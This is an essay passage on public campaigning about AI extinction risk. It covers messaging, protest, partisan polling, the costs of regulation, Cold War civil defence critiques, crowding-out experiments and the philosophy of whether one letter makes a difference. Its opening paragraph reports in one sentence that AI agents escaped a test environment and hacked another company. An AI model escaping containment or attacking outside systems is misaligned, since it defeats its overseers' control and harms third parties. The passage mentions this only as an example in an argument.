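Campaigners also disagree about what to tell the public. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, objects that claims about the end of civilisation make AI seem more powerful than it is, which helps the companies selling it. He expects AI to change work in the way spreadsheets did. He points out that AI can take a worker's job without being better than her if it is good enough and cheap enough for an employer to choose it, and that a person makes that choice. He is right about employers, but claims about catastrophe could be true even if they help AI companies. AI also differs from spreadsheets in that it can act in ways its developers did not intend. This year, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company.

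Present harms bring in people who aren't moved by talk of extinction. Action Network's *No AI money in politics* asks politicians to refuse donations from Leading the Future, citing surveillance, lost jobs and data centres that communities never agreed to. In November, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at a *Newsweek* event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way. The Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo said voters were angry less about any one issue than about a feeling that "the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

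That feeling is close to what worries MIRI, but the remedies differ. A town that refuses a data centre may just send it to the next town, and its vote doesn't limit what companies train there. A campaign about water and electricity could therefore win every local fight without much reducing the risk of extinction. The Food & Water Watch letter avoids this problem by objecting to both dirty data centres and the threat of human extinction, and calling for a law aimed mainly at extinction. This is honest as long as the sender believes both complaints. Someone who fears extinction but talks only about water bills, because that polls better, would ignore MIRI's advice to put candour ahead of winning arguments.

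### Protest and party politics

Lobbyists need politicians to agree to see them, so they have reason to be wary of disruptive protest. PauseAI keeps its demonstrations legal. Stop AI, a smaller group, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of its members. The case for disruption is that arrests make news, and polls suggest that campaigners lack attention rather than agreement. But the coverage may focus on the protesters instead of AI. MIRI warns that unethical or manipulative conduct is much more likely to backfire than to help, though a peaceful blockade need not be unethical or manipulative.

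Party politics involves a similar trade-off. Sanders sits with the Democrats in the Senate, and Casar is a Democrat. In September, Craven's (2026) *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10*, a newsletter that suggests daily tasks for Democratic activists, listed the "AI-apocalypse" alongside helping a candidate in Maine. Craven's readers already know how to call Congress, and a party that expects to gain from an issue has a reason to keep raising it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports that Democrats have a significant advantage on AI. AP-NORC found a much smaller advantage in the same month. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

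The poll in *Trump and AI* shows how the partisan polarisation that MIRI warns against could come about. 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation, but 86% of Democrats disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with only 18% of Republicans. Another 42% of Republicans were not sure, so they have not yet taken a side. Campaigners who want them to stay open to persuasion should probably avoid naming Trump in their letters.

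### The damage regulation could do

Opponents of regulation think the campaigners would do harm if they won. Slower AI development could delay medicines and make services costlier. Complicated rules favour big companies that can pay lawyers to interpret them, and a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not. Mamo, who does not oppose regulation, told the *Newsweek* audience that banning data centres across America would be a mistake, because parts of the country want the investment.

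Campaigners accept that a law can be bad. ethanelasky warns that some of the smaller bills might make a catastrophe more likely, such as plans for the government to license independent evaluators of AI. Some drafts would require evaluators to be for-profit businesses, or bar them from hiring people who had recently left a leading AI company. These rules might exclude METR, which Todd uses as an example of a group worth funding. Few AI bills attract much public attention or partisan feeling, so a handful of well-informed people may be able to change a clause like this, which thousands of calls demanding that Congress "do something" would not fix.

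Delaying advanced AI could mean that people die whom it would have saved. MIRI replies that an engineer who is very unsure whether a bridge will collapse should not send vehicles over it, but this comparison leaves out those deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as a guess, that advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten. Each year of delay would then lead to six million more deaths, and would be worth it only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (six million out of eight billion). Someone who puts that chance at 10%, and expects an extra year of safety research to remove a hundredth of it, would expect a cut of 0.1 points, which is just enough to justify the delay. If researchers made no use of the year, the six million deaths would bring no reduction in risk. People who also count future generations would accept far longer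 delays, but only if they had reason to think the extra time would reduce the risk.

Wiblin answers that slowing down would be in China's interest too, if its leaders came to see the race as unacceptably dangerous. American officials could show them the evidence that had changed minds in Washington. If that failed, the United States could offer concessions, such as looser export limits on computing power, or threaten to race and win. As a last resort it could sabotage Chinese projects, which he thinks American cyber operatives have probably infiltrated already. But China has nuclear weapons and may retaliate if it catches the United States sabotaging its most important technology, and war between great powers is one of the catastrophes that people worried about AI want to prevent.

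## The case that guidance to individuals does harm

Some critics object to the advice itself, regardless of the laws or purchases it leads to. Most of their arguments predate AI and come from disputes over civil defence. Critics of civil defence had different objections, and some apply to AI much better than others.

### Haldane and the deep shelters

Before the Second World War, J. B. S. Haldane thought that householders were being given instructions in place of something better. He had helped to design some of the first gas masks in 1915 and had watched air raids in Spain. He rejected both the government's suggestion that people who followed the official instructions would be safe and the claim, common among its opponents, that masks and sealed rooms were useless. No mask would save someone in a room full of phosgene, a choking gas. But a good one would protect its wearer in air containing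 one part of phosgene in a thousand, which would probably kill someone without a mask in a single breath.

He wanted the state to build bomb-proof shelters. With other scientists he drew up a plan for St Pancras, a London borough of 183,900 people, which The Spectator (1938) summarised. About 47,600 of them, mainly young children, their mothers, the old and the sick, would leave for the country. The other 136,300 would shelter in steel-lined tunnels 50 feet down in the clay, with electric light and filtered air. At £11 a head, the tunnels would have cost about £1.5 million.

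Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, rejected such schemes in April 1939. He told Parliament that bomb-proof shelters on any general scale would be "impossible in practice" and a mistaken policy (Hansard, 1939). The government would instead protect people from blast, splinters and falling debris. It had already distributed over 300,000 steel garden shelters, enough for 1.5 million people, and would consider heavier protection only for key points and vital services. Herbert Morrison, a Labour MP, asked whether civilians did not have an equal claim. Another MP asked if the reason was merely financial, and Anderson said it certainly was not.

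By September 1940 the bombing had begun, and The Spectator's *Bomb-proof Shelters* (1940) pointed out that new tunnels would compete with other defence work for labour and materials. Haldane admitted in a letter to The Spectator (1940) that his book was out of date, partly because he had trusted an official estimate of seven minutes' warning. He still claimed that his plan would have given everyone in the crowded parts of London a bomb-proof shelter.

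It is hard to show that the garden shelters displaced the tunnels. Anderson said that any deep shelters would be an addition to lighter protection, and his objections to them were practical. The garden shelters did give him something to offer MPs who wanted more. But when the Blitz began, Londoners occupied Underground stations against official wishes, and the government gave way and started to build a few deep shelters. Household measures may therefore have made it easier for ministers to refuse deep shelters, but they did not stop people from demanding more protection. In any case, Haldane objected to relying on masks and sealed rooms alone, and he never told people to discard their masks.

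### Making nuclear war acceptable

After 1945, other critics argued that preparing for a nuclear war made such a war more acceptable. In the 1950s the American government held a yearly drill, Operation Alert, and New York State made it an offence not to take cover. During the June 1955 drill, a group of pacifists, including Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement, sat in the park outside New York's City Hall. They refused to pretend that people could hide from a hydrogen bomb. Police arrested more than two dozen of them, and the judge who set their bail blamed them for the drill's simulated deaths in New York. In 1960 two young mothers organised hundreds of people to refuse to take cover. A larger crowd refused in 1961, and the government held no drill in 1962.

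The historian E. P. Thompson took up the argument in Britain with *Protest and Survive* (1980), a pamphlet whose title parodied the Home Office's booklet *Protect and Survive*. He was answering the historian Michael Howard, who had argued in a letter to *The Times* that civil defence was essential to deterrence. Britain was about to accept American cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union might attack their bases. Howard thought nobody would believe that Britain was prepared to fight if its population had no protection.

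Thompson thought this revealed the real purpose of the advice, which was to make a threat of nuclear war believable. He also argued that talk of refuges and survivors got people used to the idea that a country could survive a nuclear war, and so made one more likely. He wrote that protest was "the only realistic form of civil defence".

Howard argued that a believable threat makes war less likely, so protection and prevention work together. Others defended civil defence as insurance. Drivers wear seat belts without wanting to crash, and a government that hopes for peace may still owe its citizens instructions in case war comes. The insurance argument is stronger for a country that threatens nobody. Switzerland built its shelters without ever having nuclear weapons, so protection does not have to serve a nuclear threat. But Thompson was right that in Britain, by Howard's own account, it did.

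### Managing feelings and claiming control

The sociologist Guy Oakes regarded American civil defence as a way of managing public feeling. He called it "a necessary illusion" in his book *The Imaginary War* (1994), as quoted in *Civil defence planning in the 1960s & 1970s*, a student essay published by E-International Relations. American leaders relied on a strategy that could get their own citizens killed, and they needed those citizens to tolerate it. So they taught families that self-control and some preparation would get them through, a message that was politically useful whether or not it was true.

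British ministers seem to have thought similarly. *Hearts and minds* (Cohen, 2019) cites the historian Matthew Grant's finding that Harold Macmillan's government kept up a minimum of civil defence because it considered this vital to public support for the nuclear deterrent. But the ministers seem to have been wrong. Cohen recounts that between 1957 and 1963 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) made people much more sceptical of civil defence, yet failed to undermine their confidence in the deterrent. The American programme didn't keep people calm either. According to the same student essay, the *New York Times* received 15,000 telephone calls in nine hours during the Cuban Missile Crisis from people asking how to stay safe.

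Lee Clarke, also a sociologist, was more interested in the people who write the plans. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he used the term "fantasy documents" for plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control, such as plans to evacuate whole cities before a nuclear war or clean up an enormous oil spill. The planners need not be lying. They may know how a town empties before a hurricane and assume that a city under nuclear threat would behave in much the same way. The plan then persuades others, and perhaps the planners themselves, that somebody is in control. Defenders of planning reply that agencies that have written a plan together know whom to call, and that parts of it may work in a smaller emergency. Those benefits can be real, but a bad plan does most harm when someone uses it as a reason to permit the danger.

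This criticism applies only weakly to household guides to AI disasters. Norman claims only that a mask and some tinned food would help in certain survivable disasters, and no company needs his list to build a more powerful model. Clarke's description would fit a developer's plan for controlling superintelligence much better, if the plan relied on experience with weaker systems.

### Experiments on crowding out

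Haldane's complaint and much of Thompson's assume that people who have something to do at home will ask less of their government. Psychologists have tested this assumption, mostly on climate change. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) cites a set of American experiments that found strong crowding out, meaning that offering one measure reduced support for another. In one, 201 people considered a tax of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide. The tax had 70% support among those offered it alone, but 55% among those who could also choose a painless measure, which would put households on green electricity unless they opted out. In a later experiment, the electricity measure cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, while a similar measure about pensions had no effect.

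The effect appeared even among graduates of a public policy school. Of those asked about the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those asked about green electricity first. In the last experiment, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72% when the researchers explained how little the painless measure would achieve.

These respondents were choosing between two government policies, which is different from stocking a cupboard at home and then being asked about a law. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, came closer to testing personal action. They asked Americans to tick off the energy-saving habits they already had, such as turning off fans, and then asked about a carbon tax. Among about 3,200 people, ticking the list slightly reduced support for a tax that would cost the average consumer $60 a month. Those who ticked it were more inclined to think the tax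 unfair because they already did so much. When the researchers described the same tax as a cost to industry, the list made no difference.

Their second experiment, with about 1,600 people, shows how much the wording matters. Support for the tax was 49.8% among people who saw no list and 45% among those who ticked the list, a difference that could be due to chance. Support was 57% in a third group, who ticked the list and then wrote about how their habits reflected their values and their idea of how people should live.

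Later results are mixed. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* (2025), Goldwert, Patel and colleagues taught Americans which personal habits cut emissions most. The participants' commitment to collective action, such as voting and marching, fell by 2.1 to 2.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.9 points in a group that read a passage of Dickens instead. The effect is real but small, and the researchers had told people nothing about what voting or marching achieves. Ghasemi and colleagues found no crowding out among 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and 624 other Australians, whether they had read mainly about personal or government measures.

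Storing water is protective, while cutting one's own emissions is a small preventive action, so a household guide is better compared with advice on coping with a changed climate. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers about cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests. Some saw a video presenting the crops as a way to cope with climate change, some saw one presenting them as a way to limit it, and the rest saw neither. The video about coping increased support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions, while the one about limiting climate change had no significant effect. Neither video persuaded more farmers to plant the crops. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, found a similar increase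 among American political moderates in one experiment but not in a second. Neither experiment showed a decrease.

A likely explanation is that instructions for coping with a danger remind people that it is real. This effect can outweigh the comfort of having done something, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose a guide to AI disasters reaches 100,000 people, 2% of whom would otherwise have written to a politician. If the guide reduced letters by the same proportion as the list of habits reduced support in Sparkman's second experiment, politicians would receive about 200 fewer. If it increased letters by the same proportion as the questions about values increased support, they would receive nearly 300 more. Both figures are probably too high, because expressing support in a survey takes much less effort than writing a letter, but they suggest that whether a guide increases or reduces the number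 of letters depends on how it is written.

Raimi (2022) uses this research to advise people who recommend actions to individuals. They should choose specific actions that make a large difference and resemble the policies they hope for. They should also say truthfully how effective each action is and present it as a step towards a larger goal. Norman's guide follows some of this advice, since he is frank about what his purchases cannot do and then sends readers back to prevention. But purchases such as a respirator do not much resemble a policy such as a law on superintelligence.

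*The i-frame and the s-frame* also argues that companies opposed to regulation and taxes have long encouraged people to look for solutions in their own behaviour. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint. This criticism hardly fits AI so far, because many of the people advising individuals also want stricter control of AI companies, though a preparedness guide from an AI developer would deserve more suspicion.

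### *Protect and Survive* and the growth of CND

CND's history also counts against crowding out. The group had about 4,000 national members in 1979, the year before *Protect and Survive* went on sale, and about 100,000 by 1984. A CND pamphlet called civil defence "the cruellest confidence trick". In 1982 Raymond Briggs published *When the Wind Blows*, a picture book about an elderly couple who trustingly follow the official instructions and die of radiation sickness.

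The booklet was not the only reason people joined the protesters. In the same period Britain agreed to accept 160 American cruise missiles and to buy Trident submarines, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The figures are also poor evidence about people who followed the instructions, because hardly anyone did. Readers were alarmed that their government expected them to survive a nuclear war behind a door and some bags of earth. The booklet may have helped the protesters because it was so unconvincing, in which case better advice might have helped them less.

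### Escape, investment and acceleration

One harm alleged for AI concerns the people who build it. If powerful people expect to escape a disaster, they have less reason to prevent it. Consider a developer who cares only about himself. He will go ahead if:

*G > p × L × (1 − q)*

Here *G* is what he gains by going ahead, *p* the chance of disaster, *L* his loss if he has no refuge, and *q* the chance that a refuge prevents that loss. Someone who would otherwise accept a risk of up to 5% will accept up to 10% with a refuge that works half the time. In an extinction scenario *q* is zero, so a refuge should not affect his decision, but it will if he wrongly believes it works. The worry is reasonable for the few executives who own bunkers, though there is no good evidence that a bunker has made any of them more reckless. It does not apply to people who have no say in whether a company trains a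 more powerful model, such as a nurse with a respirator.

More people can buy AI shares as a personal hedge, expecting them to rise if AI takes over the economy and costs them their jobs. A commenter on *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* considers this the best preparation in principle, because it would pay for everything else. But the commenter refuses to do it, calling it "massively immoral" to improve one's own prospects by making human extinction more likely.

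The size of this harm depends on how a person invests. Someone who buys £1,000 of existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company. Demand from many buyers can raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money, but £1,000 will not noticeably move the price of a company worth hundreds of billions. An early investor in a private AI company, however, may pay directly for its computers. Some donors argue for holding AI shares so that they have the most to give when the danger is greatest. But how the shares influence their owner may matter more than the money, because a person whose retirement depends on AI companies has a reason to hope that a strict law will fail.

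People who set out to help may also speed up AI development. Some safety research has done so, but warnings about AI may have had a larger effect. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about who would control AGI, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic because they worried about OpenAI. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has spent two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone. Altman's remark was partly a taunt, and others would probably have built such systems anyway, though perhaps later. Still, speeding up development is the most serious of the alleged harms, because it has a plausible mechanism and prominent examples. The objection applies mainly to recruiting talented engineers and rich donors, and much less to asking members of the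 public to write to their MPs.

### Distress and violence

Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "fomenting fear". Nobody seems to have measured how much distress guidance about AI causes, as distinct from news about AI. The Cold War suggests that the danger alone is enough to cause distress. Cohen describes how young people in Britain filled their diaries with anguish about losing their future during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Some of them also went on strike from school, so fear did not always paralyse them. Mowshowitz wrote his advice for people who were already worried, and encouraged them to go on with ordinary life. That kind of guidance probably relieves more distress than it causes. A forecast of death by 2030 with no suggestion of what to do is more likely to increase distress.

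Violence is a rarer but more serious danger. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after receiving information that a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI might want to hurt its employees. Stop AI said that he was no longer a member and that the group was committed to non-violence.

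A single case cannot show whether campaigns make such threats more common. An attack would be wrong and futile, since thousands of people in several countries know how to build these systems. It would also make peaceful campaigners look dangerous. Campaign groups therefore have strong reasons to exclude violent people and to say plainly that they do not want their help. Giving desperate people something lawful to do with others might keep some of them from violence. But if a group tells its members that everyone will soon die, and its petitions then fail, it should expect a few members to give up on lawful methods.

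### When alarm leads to action

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change what people do by frightening them, mostly comes from health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling about 27,000 people. It found that the messages worked on average, and it identified no circumstances in which they backfired. They worked better when they also assured people that they could do something effective. The average person who saw a message with this assurance scored higher than about 67% of the comparison group (an effect of 0.43 standard deviations), compared with about 58% (0.21) for a message without it. Frightening messages were also better at getting people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, than at changing a habit.

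Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Telling people that an action works made frightening messages more effective, but telling them that they were capable of it did not. A sceptical analysis, *Threatening communication*, accepted only six studies as rigorous enough. In these, threats changed behaviour only when people also had good reason to think they could respond effectively.

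People act on an alarming message when they believe that the action works, but nothing a household can buy will work against a hostile superintelligence, and nobody can promise that a letter to a politician will. Advisers could get a better response by exaggerating. But the carbon tax experiments suggest that people drop their support for a law when they overrate an easier measure, so overselling respirators could weaken the demand for prevention. The safest course is to recommend each action for a danger it can reduce. It is true and encouraging to say that a respirator filters out most airborne germs. Advisers don't need to make the implausible claim that a letter will save the world, because they can truthfully say that politicians' offices notice personal letters.

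### Preparing as a sign of sincerity

The essay *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* reverses the crowding-out argument. Its writer thinks there is a decent chance of an AI apocalypse within about 20 years, more probably through war, unrest or supply chain failure than through extinction. The writer's friends do not take this seriously, often because they think anyone who believed it would behave differently. Learning to live without electricity or shops would improve the writer's chances of survival and show that the belief is sincere.

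The reasoning resembles Wiblin's argument that letters impress politicians because they take effort, and the example of the Norwegian farmers gives it some support. Yet the same behaviour could make the warning less credible. The writer admits that people associate preppers with conspiracy theories, and that this may be why those who worry about AI avoid the subject. Cheap preparations such as Norman's are also a poor sign of what their owner believes, because friends who notice her tinned food and wind-up radio will probably assume that she has read the government's leaflet about floods.

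## The case that guidance to individuals is empty

Some people think advice about AI isn't harmful but that it makes no difference whether anyone follows it. One argument for this view is that if AI makes everyone either rich or dead, private choices such as how a person saved or prepared will hardly matter. The other is that one person's contribution to a joint effort is too small to affect the result. A single letter almost certainly won't change a policy, even though thousands of letters may. A person can accept either argument without the other.

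### Rich or dead

Jeff Kaufman takes the rapid progress of AI into account when planning his work on detecting new pathogens, but mostly ignores it in his personal life. In *Personal AI Planning* he describes deciding on solar panels by looking at past returns and electricity prices. He also books dance gigs a year or more ahead, saves for retirement, and raises his children for essentially the world of the recent past. He reasons that most futures with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad, and that how wisely he saved, spent or raised his children will matter little in them. His choices matter most if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, so he plans for that.

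*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies similar reasoning to people who want to get rich before AI takes over the economy. It sees only a "tiny shoreline" of futures between annihilation and limitless plenty. It jokingly adds that even if a few oligarchs own everything, one of them has promised to give away a tenth of his wealth, so the worst anyone can expect is a moon of their own. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that even enormous wealth is finite, so somebody has to decide who gets it. One commenter on that essay says that having a nice house instead of a cheap flat makes a real difference to someone's life, but having a whole planet instead of half of one hardly does. Another replies that twice the resources might let him live twice as long.

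Kaufman's reasoning works best when the benefits of both options lie in the future. Someone choosing between two pension funds can ignore extinction, because it would make both worthless. But someone choosing between a pension and a holiday has to consider it, because she enjoys the holiday whatever happens later. This is why Levin, who also expects a very good or very bad future, recommends the trip to Italy, while Kaufman carries on as before.

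*How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests that savers estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. A woman who normally saves £500 a month, and who sees a 40% chance that it will not arrive by then, would save £200. The best amount is close to this, about £213, under the simple assumptions that £500 is a tenth of her income, she has no other pension, and an extra pound does her half as much good whenever her spending doubles. But the rule treats money as useless in every future with transformative AI, including one in which wages collapse and she needs her savings most.

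Kaufman makes some exceptions. He is a little more willing to put off uncomfortable medical treatment with long-term benefits, because medicine may improve quickly. He also wonders whether the solar panels were a mistake, since he could have redirected the money more easily if he had kept it invested.

The argument fails for survivable disasters, because a family that lives through one without becoming rich may still need clean water. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Everyone becomes rich in 45 and dies in 45, life goes on as before in nine, and one brings a terrible pandemic that most people survive. The pandemic has only a 1% chance of happening, but it accounts for a tenth of the futures in which private choices matter. Someone who sets the extremes aside, as Kaufman does, should therefore give preparation more weight relative to ordinary plans.

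Kaufman does urge people to buy a reusable mask. COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of the world's population and the 1918 flu about 2.5%. From these figures he roughly estimates a person's chance of dying in a pandemic at 0.02% a year, or 0.2% over ten years, without counting any extra risk from AI. If a mask halves the ten-year risk and its owner values her life at $14 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the mask is worth $14,000 to her. The "rich or dead" argument has little force against spending $60 on a mask, though it is a fair argument against rearranging one's whole life around a forecast.

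### One letter among thousands

The other argument comes from moral philosophy, mostly from discussions of meat and climate change. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asked whether it is wrong to take a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive just for fun. He examined many moral principles that might forbid it and found none he could defend. Climate change will happen whether or not he drives, and his drive alone could never cause it. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river already in flood.

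*It's Not My Fault* accepts that an act can cause harm even when the harm would have happened anyway. In its example, according to course notes on the paper, five people are pushing a car towards a cliff with someone inside, though three would be enough. A sixth who joins in is a cause of the death, because he intends it and is doing something unusual. The Sunday driver intends no harm and is doing something ordinary. An objection in the notes is that knowledge can be enough for responsibility. A man who helped push the car for exercise, knowing that someone was inside, would still be to blame.

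Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks individuals have a duty to make governments act. In his view, it is better to enjoy the drive while campaigning to make it illegal than to stay at home and feel virtuous. Godoy calls this an indirect duty, rather than a direct duty to cut one's own emissions. But if the argument excuses the driver, it also seems to excuse someone who never campaigns. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, points out that one signature or one person at a protest is as unlikely to change a government's decision as one drive is to change the climate.

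The most direct reply is that large effects consist of small ones. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) defended the Sunday driver again, and the philosopher Richard Chappell responded in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020). He argues that if a large amount of greenhouse gas does harm and a small enough amount does not, there may be some smallest amount that does harm. The molecule that brings the total to that amount would then make the difference between harm and no harm.

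Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, turned this idea into a calculation. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but when the butcher has sold 25, he orders 25 more. A customer who has no idea how many chickens the others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting the lives of 25 chickens, so on average she affects one. The same calculation works for letters. If every thousandth letter triggers a change worth 1,000 units of good:

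*expected value of a letter = 1/1,000 × 1,000 units = 1 unit*

The number of letters needed for each change makes no difference as long as the benefit grows with it. It also doesn't matter who sends the thousandth letter. If exactly 3,000 people write, there would have been one change fewer if any one of them had not written, but if 3,427 people write, no single letter affects the outcome. Nobody knows the total in advance, so each writer has a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will be a multiple of 1,000 and her letter will be needed.

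Perhaps politicians don't react in steps but grow gradually more worried with each letter. Kagan answers this objection by imagining a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to notice. The victim says he is not in pain when every switch is off and says he is when all 1,000 are on. If someone asks him after each switch, his answer must change at some point, and that switch made a difference he could feel. Likewise, if a minister is unconcerned when he has received no letters and persuaded when he has received 10,000, he must change his mind somewhere in between. Nefsky disagrees and thinks that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference.

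### Slack in the system

Kagan makes an exception for people who know they are far from a threshold. A customer who learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today knows that her purchase, the 67th, will not change the order. Kagan thinks such knowledge is rare. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that people often have something close to it.

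Budolfson imagines a man called Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, or one shirt on average. But sales never come near 18,000, so the real chance is far lower. Budolfson calls the unsold shirts a buffer, and finds similar slack in the supply of meat and electricity. When someone turns off a light, the effect is too small for a power station to detect. He also compares buying meat to voting, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is almost zero when one candidate has a reliable lead.

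Richard's case shows how much a purchase's expected effect can depend on unlikely events. If his sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that one purchase takes him past 18,000 is about 1 in 80 billion. The customer then causes about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt on average. But suppose there is also a 1% chance each month of a craze, in which sales could land anywhere between 16,000 and 26,000. The chance that her purchase is decisive rises to about one in a million, and she causes about one two-hundredth of a shirt on average. This is still much less than Kagan's figure of one shirt, but it is tens of thousands of times more than under the bell curve alone, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a craze.

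Letters about AI may follow a similar pattern. Suppose a representative's office usually gets 40 a month, and the representative would change position only at 1,000. A forty-first letter would not change that position, so most of the value of writing depends on a surge in letters, perhaps after an accident. Such a surge is more likely than a craze for paper T-shirts, because public opinion on AI is already moving. Only evidence from real politicians can show whether such thresholds exist and where they are.

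Defenders of Kagan's calculation reply that sellers choose their buffers by looking at past sales. If Richard sold only 9,000 shirts a month for a year, he would probably stop printing 20,000, so customers who stay away do eventually affect him. Chappell gives another reply in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), arguing that a buffer that gives one person a good reason not to bother usually gives the whole group the same reason. If all the likely participants together could not get through the buffer, their joint effort would be pointless too. If they could, each of them has some chance of making the difference.

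Chappell's reply matters especially for guidance, because advisers speak to many people at once. If a guide persuades 2,000 readers to write to a minister who needed 600 more letters to change his mind, the guide has succeeded even though no single reader's letter was necessary. The adviser is therefore right to ask everyone for a letter, even though a reader can be right that her own will change nothing.

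### Eight lives from one in a billion

Even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction can seem worth taking. If a million letters raised the chance of an effective treaty on AI by one percentage point, and the treaty would cut the chance of extinction by ten points, the letters together would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each letter would cut it by one in a billion, which would save eight of the world's eight billion people on average.

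At $14 million a life, a letter that takes an hour to write and saves eight lives is worth $112 million. If slack in the political system makes a letter a thousand times less effective than average, it is still worth $112,000. But with as much slack as Richard's business has without the craze, it is worth about $7, less than most people would want for an hour's work. The case for writing therefore depends heavily on how much slack there is.

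One objection, which Nefsky raises about climate change, is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. People may know that a drive has a tiny chance of doing harm but be unable to say how tiny, or to weigh it against the pleasure of the drive. Her worry applies equally to the letters. If both percentages in the example could be ten times too high or too low, the answer lies anywhere between 0.08 and 800 lives. A rough estimate can still be enough for a decision that takes little time, since even 0.08 lives would justify an hour of most people's time. It is not enough for a decision that requires a large sacrifice, such as leaving a career, where a hundredfold error could reverse the answer. Someone who refuses to estimate still has to choose whether to write.

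A more serious objection is that the letter may do harm. If it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit falls from 8 lives to 0.16. If the two percentages are swapped, the result is an expected loss of 0.16 lives. Hardly anyone can tell 51% from 49% in politics, so the letter's expected effect could be either good or bad.

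*The Cluelessness Objection* discusses a general form of this problem. The philosopher James Lenman pointed out that any act has effects nobody can foresee, and that these may be much larger than the visible ones. Saving a child's life could lead, generations later, to the birth of a tyrant. The usual answer is to judge acts by their expected value. Nobody has more reason to expect a tyrant than a great benefactor, so the unknown effects cancel out and the visible good of saving the child remains. Nefsky applies the same reasoning to the weather. Driving a car could shift a storm's path through a chain of tiny disturbances, but it is as likely to steer the storm away from a town as towards one.

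This answer works only for effects people know nothing about. Campaigning about AI could also backfire in known ways. It could turn safety into a partisan cause, or persuade investors that AI is powerful enough to deserve more investment. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, so someone has to weigh them against the good the campaign might do. That is often easier for a specific action than for campaigning in general. For instance, a polite letter about one clause in a bill is less likely to polarise people than a stunt.

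People also object that this kind of reasoning lets any small chance of a vast outcome outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism and illustrate it with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. The victim doesn't believe him, but however unlikely she thinks his promise is, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good deal. The letter-writer has the same problem if she counts everyone who might ever live. If 10³⁰ people could live in the future, an eccentric scheme with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving them would save ten billion lives on average, so she would have to drop her letter and work on the scheme.

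One response is to ignore all chances below some limit, such as one in a million. But then none of the million letter-writers has a reason to write, even if their letters together would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the no-difference argument applies again. The limit would also rule out sensible precautions. An American's chance of dying on a ten-mile drive is roughly one in ten million, and she is still right to wear a seat belt. Another response is to cap how much any outcome can be worth, but then beyond some point saving more lives adds almost no value. A third is to treat a promise as less believable the more it offers, so that the stranger can no longer win by naming a bigger number.

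The letter is easier to defend than the stranger's offer because its estimated benefit counts only people alive now and depends on a familiar process, in which voters influence a government and the government makes a law. The figure of eight lives is still no more reliable than the guesses behind it, and it is not a good reason to give up something one needs.

### Helping without making a difference

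All these calculations assume that an act is useful only if it might change the outcome. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, rejects that assumption. Her example is the American election of that year. Many people would vote for Hillary Clinton because they thought their vote helped to elect her, though few imagined that she would win or lose by one vote. Nefsky thinks they were right, because in her view an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. She accepts that some contributions are superfluous, so she needs a way to tell which ones help that does not depend on whether they make a difference.

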